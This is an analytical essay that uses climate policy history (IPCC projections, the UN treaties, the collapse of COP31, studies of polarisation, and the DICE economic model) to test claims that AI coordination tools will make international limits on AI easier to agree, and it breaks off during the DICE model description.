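# Climate policy as a test of whether better information brings agreement, and its lessons for AI coordination tools

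## The claim about AI tools and the climate comparison

Coordination tools are technologies that help parties forecast, bargain, verify or commit. Many newer ones use AI, and some researchers who worry about advanced AI expect these tools to make an agreement on limiting it easier to reach in a few years than it is now. Climate policy gives a reason to doubt this. Since the late 1970s, scientists have sharpened their projections of warming, economists have estimated the cost of the damage, and governments have learned to measure emissions from the ground and from orbit. But over the same decades, fossil fuel use and the wealth that depends on it grew, and the binding limits that governments accepted stayed weak.

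In this comparison, "information" means anything a party can learn about the facts, including how likely a harm is, what a limit would cost, and whether the other parties are keeping their commitments. "Agreement" means adopted rules that bind the main parties. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, because a government can adopt a text but never ratify it, ratify it and then ignore it, or comply with a rule too weak to affect the harm.

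### What supporters of the tools expect

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, sets out the hope in *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026). The paper describes near-term AI systems that would show a large group where its members already agree, bargain on behalf of each party through a neutral intermediary, settle disputes cheaply, and check compliance without exposing anyone's secrets. People could then trust agreements that nobody can now enforce, and find deals that leave every side better off.

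In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives a reason this might work. It thinks that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding a situation, failing to foresee consequences or missing a less harmful solution, and that few come from malice. It cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that when leaders fight a war instead of agreeing to a less destructive settlement, the cause is often difficulty sharing information or making reliable commitments. If those are the usual obstacles, a machine that can share information safely and monitor promises would address them directly.

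Proposals for AI treaties also rest partly on the expectation that better information will bring agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt centred on the United States and China, and expects other countries to join once they understand the risks better. Verification serves a different purpose, which is to show whether countries are keeping an agreement. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), rival countries agree to restrict the size of new training runs, the computing jobs that produce AI models, and each needs evidence that the other is complying. An earlier study, *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, recommends building ways to monitor computing power now, so that a later agreement can use them.

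Supporters mostly do not advise waiting. 80,000 Hours warns that the tools could arrive after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human intellectual work), when it might be too late to use them against a catastrophe. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, argue that people cannot always leave such problems to future AI systems. One can therefore predict that agreement will be easier later and still urge haste. The prediction still affects where effort goes. 80,000 Hours observes that anyone can build a tool without asking permission, whereas slowing AI down requires officials or companies to agree, and that toolmakers will meet less resistance because they do not threaten powerful companies' profits.

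### The counter-claim

The opposing argument also starts from that last observation. On this view, the vested interests against limits grow faster during the wait than the tools improve. A vested interest is a party whose assets, income or power would lose value under a proposed limit. The number of such parties rises each year as firms build data centres, employees reorganise their work around AI and finance ministries come to count on the revenue. The end state is economic entrenchment, in which so much capital, income and daily work depends on an activity that limiting it has become costly.

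Advocates of a treaty already accept that delay causes problems. The superintelligence proposal warns that the longer an arrangement takes, the more likely hardware is to spread and supply-chain bottlenecks are to loosen. These changes mainly make enforcement harder. Entrenchment adds a political problem, because more people gain a reason to oppose the rule before there is anything to enforce.

The two camps also read climate history differently. 80,000 Hours argues for the tools partly by citing failures of human decision-making, including the decades in which institutions ignored climate scientists. The other camp holds that many of those institutions understood the scientists well enough but refused limits because they stood to lose from them. On this reading the conflict is distributional, a dispute over who gains and who loses rather than over facts. A better model can narrow the range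 of projected sea-level rise but can't determine which country should close its mines first. Forethought comes close to conceding this when it says that very deep disagreements about values might persist even in the more sensible world it envisions.

Free riding and veto players can also stop parties who agree on every fact from reaching an agreement. A free rider benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself, and a veto player is a party that can block an agreement on its own. When a limit is worth having overall but would ruin a particular party, the standard remedy is a side payment, a transfer that compensates that party for accepting an agreement it would otherwise refuse. Information can even make agreement harder, because parties sometimes accept a rule more readily when they do not know who will lose by it (the veil of uncertainty).

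### Consensus in the UN climate talks

Veto players matter a great deal in climate policy because almost every decision at the COP, the yearly conference of the parties to the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), needs consensus. Governments never adopted the COP's rules of procedure, so they apply a draft that leaves out rule 42, which covers voting. The secretariat's *Guide for Presiding Officers* (UNFCCC, 2017) follows UN practice in defining consensus as general agreement without a vote, in the absence of any formal objection. A three-quarters majority can amend the existing treaties, but a new protocol needs consensus. Chairs still have some latitude. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) recounts how objections from six countries prevented the formal adoption of the Copenhagen Accord in 2009, and how a year later in Cancún the COP president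 overruled Bolivia and declared that consensus did not mean unanimity.

COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, illustrates the rule. Its presidency proposed two overarching decisions, the "Antalya Pact", which did not mention fossil fuels. The EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, and the pact was not adopted, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The Hindustan Times reported in *'COP-llapse' in Turkey* that Saudi Arabia and other countries strongly opposed wording on a phase-out. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, put most of the blame on the EU and write that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its gaps. On either account, the governments that formally rejected the pact wanted a stronger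 limit. A party that blocks an agreement is therefore not always protecting a vested interest, and one that takes the danger more seriously may become harder to satisfy.

Changing the consensus rule also requires consensus, as Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, complained in remarks that appear in the National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*. The UN climate body announced reforms in December 2026 but kept the consensus requirement, The Straits Times reported in *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026).

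### A signing test

A small calculation shows where the rival claims part. It is an illustration made for this text, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a party signs a proposed limit if

p × b − c − t ≥ 0

where p is the probability, as the party believes it, that the harm will occur without the limit; b is the loss the party avoids if the limit prevents that harm; c is what the limit costs that party; and t is the cost of bargaining over the deal and checking that others keep it. Forecasts work on p. Negotiation and verification tools work mainly on t. Entrenchment raises c.

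| Case | p | b | c | t | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 10 | 3 | 1 | +1 | Signs |
| Late | 0.95 | 10 | 12 | 0.2 | −2.7 | Refuses |
| Late, with perfect tools | 1 | 10 | 12 | 0 | −2 | Refuses |

Early on, the party thinks the harm is as likely as not, so it expects the limit to avoid a loss of 5. The limit costs 3 and the talks cost 1, so it signs for a net gain of 1. Later, it is nearly certain of the harm, and bargaining and checking cost a fifth as much as before. The expected benefit has risen to 9.5, but the limit now costs 12, so it refuses.

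Perfect tools can raise p to 1 and cut t to 0, which leaves b − c. If c exceeds b, the party will still refuse this deal, even with full knowledge and free verification.

Below that ceiling, the outcome depends on how fast c grows compared with the improvement in p and t. The highest cost the party will accept is p × b − t, which is 4 in the early case and 9.3 in the late one. The tools have more than doubled this limit, and the party refuses only because c quadrupled to 12. If c had risen to 9 instead, the party would have signed with 0.3 to spare, and the optimists would have been right that waiting did not lose the deal. Deciding which camp is right therefore requires evidence about these rates, not just the formula.

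Side payments could get past the ceiling, and they are the strongest argument for the tools. If a second party can meet the limit easily and has a late result of +5, the two parties together stand to gain 2.3. If the second party pays the first 3, the first ends at +0.3, the second at +2, and both sign. AI negotiators might find such a transfer where human diplomats miss it, and with cheap verification, each instalment could depend on compliance. But this works only if the combined result is positive. If the second party's result were only +2, the pair would lose 0.7 and no payment could satisfy both.

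The parties can also fight over the transfer. The recipient has a reason to exaggerate its losses, and each possible payer would prefer that somebody else paid. Climate finance, which serves partly as a side payment, has run into similar trouble. Governments promised at COP30 to triple funding for climate adaptation by 2035. In Antalya they could not agree on a baseline for that promise or a clear way to track it, and Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) also reports indecision over a proposed target of $120bn.

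The test makes simplifications that bias it in different directions. It attributes all of b to the party's own signature. A would-be free rider that expects to get 8 of those 10 units from other countries' restraint should count only the remaining 2, and it then refuses even in the early case, because 0.5 × 2 − 3 − 1 = −3. Good information can also lower p, if the harm turns out to be less likely than people feared, and a refusal is then not a failure of the tools. A clever negotiator may also lower c by finding a version of the limit that costs the holdout less.

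The test also has no term for rivalry. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers two similar factors: how strongly states believe in the risk, and how much growth they would give up, which it takes to be a substantial and sustained rise in GDP growth rates. It adds that a state's incentives may depend sensitively on the gap in AI capabilities between the leading country and the next. Whatever they believe about p, a country that is ahead may fear losing its lead, and one that is behind may fear being kept behind.

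### What the climate record could show

To support the counter-claim, the record would have to show that governments accepted the scientific basis for limits but refused them for reasons of cost or revenue, and that the interests behind the refusals grew while the information improved. Weak treaties alone are not enough. COP31 offers a little evidence of this. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that there might be no consensus in the negotiating room but there was "no ambiguity in the science", as allAfrica reported in *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses As EU and Others Reject Draft*. But the same talks included a dispute over the timing of work by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses the research, and in 2018 Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States refused to "welcome" its report on 1.5°C of warming. A government that resists a scientific report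 may doubt it, or may understand it and fear how others will use it, and it is hard to tell these motives apart from outside.

Evidence against the counter-claim would include treaties in which new knowledge changed a holdout's position, and periods in which c fell while the parties waited. The second may apply to climate, since cheaper clean energy lowers the cost of giving up fossil fuels. Modest agreements may also have achieved more than their texts suggest. Simon Stiell, who heads the UN climate body, credits the 2015 Paris Agreement with helping to cut projected warming by the end of the century from almost 5°C to 2.6°C. He is defending the process he runs, and his claim leaves open how much of the fall would have come from cheaper technology anyway, but a fair test has to take the claim into account.

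Even a complete climate record would be one case without a control. Nobody can rerun the history with worse science or without oil companies. Several explanations therefore fit the same history, and the lack of a voting rule is a serious one. The Climate Home News opinion article *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules* argues that a carefully designed voting rule would almost certainly have allowed much stronger language throughout the negotiations. Depledge is more guarded, noting that the lack of such a rule did not prevent the adoption of the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement, though it set a much higher bar than a vote would have. A stronger text would also not have bound a government that declined to ratify it.

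By Depledge's account, the consensus rule dates from the run-up to the first COP in 1995, when oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a rule that would have allowed votes as a last resort. They did so on the advice of American lobbyists with links to the fossil fuel industry. This is good evidence that vested interests can stop agreement, but weaker evidence that delay was the cause, because those interests were already strong enough to shape the rules at the first conference.

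Forethought does not claim that better information is sufficient for agreement, which a single case could refute. The dispute is over how much the tools help compared with how much the cost of a limit rises, and one history cannot supply a general rate for either. The climate record also tests some of the tools better than others. Decades of projections bear on p, and emissions monitoring bears on part of t, but human diplomats did the bargaining throughout, so the record holds little direct evidence on what automated negotiation would have changed.

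## Climate projections and the UN treaties, 1979 to 2026

Climate scientists sum up much of what they know about warming in one number, climate sensitivity. It is the long-run rise in the Earth's average surface temperature after the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air doubles and the climate has had time to settle. Every doubling adds roughly the same warming, so the eventual rise from carbon dioxide alone is about

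ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀)

where S is the sensitivity, C₀ the starting concentration and C the new one. The air held about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and passed 420 in the 2020s, which is half as much again. The base-2 logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.585, so a sensitivity of 3°C implies roughly 1.8°C of eventual warming. With a sensitivity of 1.5°C the same carbon dioxide would bring only 0.9°C, and with 4.5°C it would bring 2.6°C.

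### Forty years of projections

In 1979, a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated for the US National Academy of Sciences how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Its report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, drew on early computer models from two American teams, one giving about 2°C and the other about 4°C. The group allowed for error on either side and settled on 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. It also noted that the oceans would absorb heat and delay the visible warming. Verner Suomi warned in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

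Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it has since completed six full assessments. The table lists each assessment with the UN agreements that followed it.

| Assessment | Range for a doubling of CO2 | Human role in the warming | What governments agreed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | Not yet visible | Nothing |
| First IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | Warming fits the models but could be natural | Convention, 1992 |
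| Second, 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | "Discernible" influence | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 |
| Third, 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | Likely the main cause | Kyoto enters into force, 2005 |
| Fourth, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | Very likely the main cause | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 (not adopted) |
| Fifth, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | Extremely likely the main cause | Paris Agreement, 2015 |
| Sixth, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | Unequivocal | Dubai text, 2023; Belém, 2025; no overarching decision at Antalya, 2026 |

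The estimated range for climate sensitivity hardly moved for more than thirty years. The IPCC raised the bottom end in 2007, then lowered it again in 2013. Over the same period, scientists became more confident that people were causing the warming. The sixth assessment narrowed the range by combining separate evidence from the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. A very low sensitivity is hard to reconcile with all three. At 420 parts per million, the new range implies between 1.5°C and 2.3°C of eventual warming, which mostly rules out the possibility that the problem will turn out to be minor.

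The projections also did well against later measurements. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observed warming within the margin of error. A projection can miss because the model gets the physics wrong or because the modeller assumes the wrong future emissions, which depend on economics and politics. The paper therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, and 14 of the 17 projections matched.

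The middle scenario of James Hansen's well-known 1988 projection gave about 50% more warming than the world then experienced, largely because he overestimated future levels of methane and of the gases that governments were about to restrict to protect the ozone layer. His model did well once these assumptions were corrected. This test covers only the global average temperature, and the margins of error are wide for projections with a short record. Still, a government that trusted the mainstream projections in the 1980s or 1990s would not have been badly misled about the size of the problem, and neither would Exxon, whose own scientists made projections of similar quality.

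### What the agreements bound governments to do

The last column of the table does not grow stricter towards the bottom, as it would if better knowledge led directly to stronger limits. Governments accepted binding caps on emissions in 1997, when scientists would commit only to a "discernible" human influence, and have accepted no comparable caps since the Paris Agreement. But more countries now have some obligation to act, so the treaties have not simply weakened.

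The 1992 convention requires all parties to report their emissions and run programmes to limit them, and requires the richest to help pay for developing countries' efforts, but it does not cap emissions. European governments wanted a firm target with a date, but the administration of George H. W. Bush refused. The industrialised countries accepted only an "aim" of returning emissions to 1990 levels. The convention also divides countries by wealth and history and calls on the industrialised ones to lead. Most later disputes have been about that division.

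The Kyoto Protocol set legally binding emissions caps for industralised countries, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012, but none for developing countries. Five months before the final talks, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada later withdrew from the protocol.

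Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all 36 countries that stayed in as full participants formally complied, nine of them with the help of emission credits from elsewhere. But much of the reduction in emissions came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry in the 1990s, which no climate treaty had caused. A second round of caps, for 2013 to 2020, took legal effect only on the last day of 2020, because too few governments had ratified it earlier.

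In Copenhagen, governments tried to bring in the large emerging economies. Rich countries wanted China and India to accept commitments that outsiders could check, but China and India pointed to the rich countries' far larger past emissions. The resulting accord named 2°C as the limit for warming and promised developing countries $100bn a year by 2020, but it was not legally binding.

The Paris Agreement avoided the dispute by letting each government write its own target. Every party must submit a national pledge, report on it and renew it every five years, but is not legally bound to meet it. The agreement aims to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. In the closing hours of the conference, the American delegation noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide cuts. That word might have created a legal duty that needed the Senate's approval, so the organisers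 changed it to "should" and called the original a drafting error. The episode shows how far the designers shaped the treaty to avoid a Senate veto.

Later decisions addressed fossil fuels directly. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, governments called on one another to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". The conference decision had no enforcement behind it, and this wording replaced the "phase-out" that many countries had wanted and oil exporters had resisted. At COP30 in Belém two years later, more than 80 countries pushed to go further. *Final deal at Cop30 stops short of commitment* (Bardsley, 2025) reported that the final text referred only indirectly to the Dubai decision, and that the Brazilian presidency moved the matter into a voluntary road map supported by slightly fewer than half the countries. The target date for the promised tripling of adaptation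 funding also moved from 2030 to 2035 during drafting.

### Antalya: agreement on the warming, not on the fuels

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published its *Emissions Gap Report 2026* three weeks before the Antalya talks opened. The yearly report compares what governments promise with what their temperature goals require. UNEP concluded that the world could no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without a significant overshoot. Even on the best path still open, warming would peak at about 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century, with a roughly even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.

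The draft COP31 deal accepted that temperatures would exceed 1.5°C in the coming years and that the remaining carbon budget (the carbon dioxide the world can still emit before passing the limit) was shrinking fast, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*. The negotiators did not fight over either point. The draft also proposed raising electricity's share of final energy use to 35% by 2035 and expanding carbon capture to billions of tonnes. An earlier draft had linked the electricity target to tripling renewable capacity, but the final draft dropped the link. As Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* reports, about half of the world's electricity still comes from coal and gas, so a country could meet the target without cleaner power.

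The EU rejected the text, objecting that it did not name the main cause of the problem and risked suggesting that carbon capture could replace emission cuts. Panama's chief negotiator, Ana Aguilar, said that it repeated old commitments and weakened some of them, according to Hindustan Times' *No deal*. The United Kingdom, Norway, Belize and Vanuatu also rejected it, according to Olive Oil Times' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*.

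Other governments disliked the draft but would have let it pass. The draft acknowledged that past emissions had used up at least four-fifths of the carbon budget for 1.5°C. India, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that resists taking on the same duties as rich states, wanted to know whose emissions those were. The Saudi negotiator made a similar argument for the Arab countries, which he said had produced less than 2% of historical emissions. Both negotiators accepted the science and argued about who should bear the burden.

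Governments disagreed about naming fossil fuels even though everyone at the talks already knew what coal and oil do to the climate. Naming the cause also means naming the product whose sales must shrink. An oil exporter has little to lose from a paragraph about rising temperatures, but much more to lose from one that lenders, courts and later conferences could cite against new oil fields.

#### Who blocked the deal

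Accounts of the last two days conflict, and most come from people with a stake in which one is believed. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, who spoke for the EU, told AFP that "some oil states" had hijacked the summit. Hindustan Times likewise reports that Saudi Arabia and Russia resisted stronger wording, while more than 130 countries wanted the text to restate the Dubai commitment.

Chatterjee and Kung, who write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group close to developing-country negotiators, dispute that number. Their unnamed sources say that more than 100 countries, including those in the Arab Group, the African Group and the Like-Minded Developing Countries, did not support the EU's demand. Fewer than 200 governments take part in the talks, so both counts cannot be right if they describe the same proposal. But they may describe different ones. The 130 in the Hindustan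 Times account wanted to repeat words that everyone had accepted in 2023, while the demand that Chatterjee and Kung describe was to include Brazil's voluntary road map, which had never had consensus, so a government could easily support the first and oppose the second.

Turkish presidency sources gave another account, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. They said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then raised objections over trade. Many developing countries oppose the EU's carbon border charge, a levy on the emissions embodied in certain imports, and wanted the pact to address such measures. If the account is true, a deal on fossil fuel wording was within reach and failed over trade. But the presidency had reason to say it had nearly succeeded, and the EU's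 public explanation was about fossil fuels.

Olive Oil Times reports that some observers thought the EU's stand on fuels also gave it cover to avoid larger payments. Negotiators from developing countries accused European governments of asking others to give up fossil fuels while buying gas from Africa. The EU's stated reason could still have been true, since a government can want both a stronger limit and a smaller bill, but these accusations help explain why a concession on wording might not have been enough.

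#### What governments did adopt

The conference still reached agreement on 36 agenda items, by the presidency's count. The decisions included rules for a work programme on climate finance, a three-year extension of the programme on a "just transition" for workers and communities, guidance on carbon markets, and the transfer of the Adaptation Fund from Kyoto to the Paris Agreement. Chatterjee and Kung call the main outcomes weak and give no total. Their list mixes agenda items with separate decisions, including seven on technology, which helps explain why press counts differ.

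Items that failed included the programme for raising ambition on emission cuts, guidance on what national pledges should contain, and an item on how the UN talks take decisions. Khaama Press' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Deal Amid Fossil Fuel Disputes* reported that more than 90 countries signed a voluntary pledge on electrification. So the UN process continued and countries willing to act found others to act with, but the countries as a whole could not agree on a statement about limiting fossil fuels.

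Prothom Alo also reports that Saudi Arabia, India and Kenya tried to delay the next IPCC reports. Governments are due to review progress under the Paris Agreement in 2028, and a report published after that cannot inform the review. The attempt would be hard to explain if information had no influence.

### The American withdrawals

The United States was absent from Antalya, so a US veto cannot explain the collapse, but its exits weaken the agreements in other ways. It has left the Paris Agreement twice, both times under President Trump. The first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and President Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect in January 2026 (Inside Climate News, *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*).

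That same month, Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international bodies, including the 1992 convention and the IPCC. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect one year after the UN receives formal notice, so the US could leave in January 2027 at the earliest. The IPCC has no treaty to leave, and its members are the states that belong to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization. In practice, withdrawal means that the government stops funding the IPCC, nominating authors and attending the sessions that approve the reports.

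These decisions have no obvious link to any new doubt within climate science. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* notes that Trump has called climate change a hoax. His second term began more than three years after the IPCC called human influence on the climate unequivocal. US emissions then rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. The US case therefore involves both cost and a real disagreement about the facts, even though the country has some of the best climate scientists in the world.

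### Why shared evidence need not produce shared belief

An obvious explanation is that the public does not understand the science. Kahan and colleagues (2012) tested this explanation in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*. They measured the scientific knowledge and numerical skill of 1,540 American adults, recorded their cultural outlook, and asked them to rate the risk from climate change from 0 to 10. If ignorance were the problem, people who scored higher on knowledge and skill should have rated the risk higher, and their ratings should have differed less by cultural outlook.

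Across the whole sample, higher scorers were slightly less concerned. Concern tended to rise with knowledge and skill among people with an egalitarian and communal outlook, but it fell among people who favoured hierarchy and individual self-reliance. The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among the members most able to follow the evidence. Kahan's explanation is that a person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can strongly affect how friends and colleagues see them. People therefore have a reason to defend their group's view, and better reasoning skills help them do it.

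The study surveyed people only once, so it could not show that learning science causes anyone to polarise. Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, found a similar pattern in a different national survey. They found it for climate change, evolution and stem cell research, where politics or religion already divided Americans, but saw little sign of it for genetically modified food.

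Druckman and McGrath (2019) question the explanation rather than the pattern. In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, they argue that people who only want the truth would also diverge if they trusted different sources. In an example with invented numbers, two people each think it 50% likely that a harm is real, and both read a report that says it is. The first thinks its writers would raise the alarm 90% of the time if the harm were real and 10% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, this person's belief should rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. The second agrees with the 90% figure but thinks the writers would raise the alarm 80% of the time even if there were no harm, so this person's belief should rise only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. Both reason correctly, and a more accurate report would not close the gap unless the second person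 could tell that it was more accurate.

Hornsey, Harris and Fielding (2018), in *Relationships among conspiratorial beliefs, conservatism and climate scepticism across nations*, compared the United States with 24 other countries and found that political outlook predicted climate scepticism more strongly and consistently in the United States. The link was weak in most of the other countries. This suggests that something in a country's politics creates the division, and that conservatives do not inevitably reject the science.

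Plain information can also shift opinion a little. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) told people how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing the warming. Participants corrected their estimates of the consensus and became slightly more convinced and more worried, but their support for public action did not directly increase. In the previous section's signing test, the message raised p, the believed probability of harm, but did not bring people to accept a limit.

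It is uncertain how much of this applies to governments. Unlike most survey respondents, negotiators have expert advisers and a strong reason to predict correctly. But they work for governments that voters elect, and American voters divided over climate change during the same period in which the evidence improved. In 1997, nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats told Gallup pollsters that the effects of warming had begun. Dunlap and McCright (2008) found in *A Widening Gap* that the parties were more than 30 percentage points apart by 2008.

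The US Senate voted unanimously against a Kyoto-style treaty in 1997, when supporters of both parties still agreed on the facts. The senators said they objected to the cost and to the exemption of competitors. American resistance to a binding limit therefore came before the public polarised over the science, and persuading everyone of the facts might only have returned the country to its position in 1997.

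### What the agreements achieved

The record also supports a more favourable view of what better information can do. There would have been no talks without the science, because carbon dioxide is invisible and its effects take decades to appear. The UN General Assembly opened negotiations on the convention in December 1990, a few months after the first IPCC assessment. Better information later changed what governments committed themselves to. In 2018 the IPCC reported that holding warming to 1.5°C would require global carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero (no more emitted than removed) around 2050. Britain wrote a net-zero target for 2050 into law the next year, on the advice of an official committee that relied on that report, and many other governments followed.

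Projected warming has also fallen, and UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering it and in encouraging renewable energy, as Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reported. Global emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but by 0.8% a year from 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as in 2024, but the figures are too uncertain to show whether emissions have peaked.

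Progress in the latest reports is less clear. UNEP's projections of warming by 2100 in its last three editions are as follows.

| Edition | If current policies continue | If governments deliver their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The abstract of the *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the 2025 improvement in projected warming to changes in method. It says the American exit would cancel another 0.1°C, so the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". Anne Olhoff, a co-author of the 2026 edition, told reporters that the outlook had since worsened because of that exit and upward revisions to past emissions. Stiell's claim that projected warming has come down to 2.6°C assumes that every government keeps its promise.

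Longer-term pledges have hardly lowered projected warming either. Before the Glasgow conference in 2021, UNEP estimated that net-zero pledges could limit warming to 2.2°C, according to The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026). The 2026 projection is about 2.1°C if all pledges and net-zero targets are met, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Meeting the pledges in full would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, whereas the best remaining path to 1.5°C requires a 45% cut.

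#### Treaties, national policy and cheap solar power

Even the real improvement is hard to credit to the treaties, because clean energy became much cheaper in the same years. Xinhua's *联合国环境署：全球减排有成效但力度仍不足* (2026), citing the UNEP study, reported that between 2013 and 2025 the world added three times as much renewable capacity, and seven times as much solar, as forecasters had expected in 2015. Solar and wind avoided 4.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Global emissions would have been about 7% higher if fossil fuels had been used instead. Forecasters could already read most of the Paris pledges in 2015, so the pledges alone cannot explain why solar exceeded the forecasts by so much.

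Cheap technology depends partly on government, however. Solar panels became about 97% cheaper between 1980 and 2012. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) estimated that policies which enlarged the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, accounted for around 60% of that fall. These were mainly national policies in a few countries, including Germany and Japan, and did not need worldwide consent. Other countries then bought the cheaper panels whether or not they cared about the climate.

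UNEP's report gives further evidence for national policy: of 69 large emission cuts in particular countries or sectors between 2000 and 2020, 63 came within two years of a new or stronger climate policy. The figure of 63 matches the findings of *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions* (Stechemesser and colleagues, 2024), which searched for sudden falls in emissions in 41 countries and compared them with about 1,500 policies. Most of the policies, however, were not followed by a large cut, and with so many in the database, some of the matches could be coincidence.

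The treaties may have encouraged these policies by giving ministers a target to meet and investors a reason to expect more such policies. Nobody can observe how much national policy there would have been without the treaties, but any effect they had was not enough to make total emissions fall. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes a year, while 124 others raised theirs by 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

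Cheaper clean energy is still the best evidence that waiting can lower the cost of a limit, the c in the signing test. For a country that imports its fuel, c has fallen a long way since Kyoto. An exporter is in a different position, because cheap solar power does not preserve the value of its oil, and a treaty would bring the loss sooner. This may be why governments in Antalya could set a figure for the growth of electricity but could not agree to name the fuels it is meant to replace.

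## Economic models of climate change and the price of carbon

The signing test compares the harm that a limit would avoid with what the limit would cost. Since about 1990, economists have tried to make this comparison for the whole world with integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, emissions, the climate and the cost of climate damage in one set of equations. They use these models to look for the level of emission cuts that would leave people best off, and to estimate the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

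The best-known model is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy). The Yale economist William Nordhaus developed it and won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for this line of work.

### How DICE works

Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, describe a recent version, DICE-2023. It treats the world as a single economy and moves forward in steps of five years. Each step begins with output:

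Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here Y is the world's output before any climate losses, A is productivity, K is the stock of capital such as machines and buildings, and L is the population, which stands in for labour. Producing this output creates emissions:

E = (σ × Y + E_land) × (1 − μ)

E is carbon dioxide emissions, σ is the carbon dioxide that each unit of output would release without controls, and E_land is emissions from land use, such as clearing forests. The control rate μ is the share of emissions that policy removes, from 0 (no controls) to 1 (no emissions). DICE-2023 treats methane and other gases in much the same way.

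Some of the carbon dioxide stays in the air, and the oceans and land absorb the rest. They absorb a smaller share as they fill up. In the research that the model draws on, about 30% of a release of 100 billion tonnes of carbon is still in the air after a century, but about 70% of a release of 5,000 billion tonnes. The carbon in the air then traps energy:

F = 3.93 × log₂(M / M₀) + F_other

F is the forcing in watts per square metre, M is the carbon in the air, M₀ is the amount before industrialisation, and F_other is the forcing from other gases. Part of the warming arrives within a few years and part takes centuries, because the deep ocean heats slowly. If the forcing stayed constant, the temperature would eventually rise by 0.764 × F. Doubling carbon dioxide alone would therefore raise it by 0.764 × 3.93, or 3°C, which matches the middle of the IPCC's range.

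Next comes the damage function, which turns warming into economic loss:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

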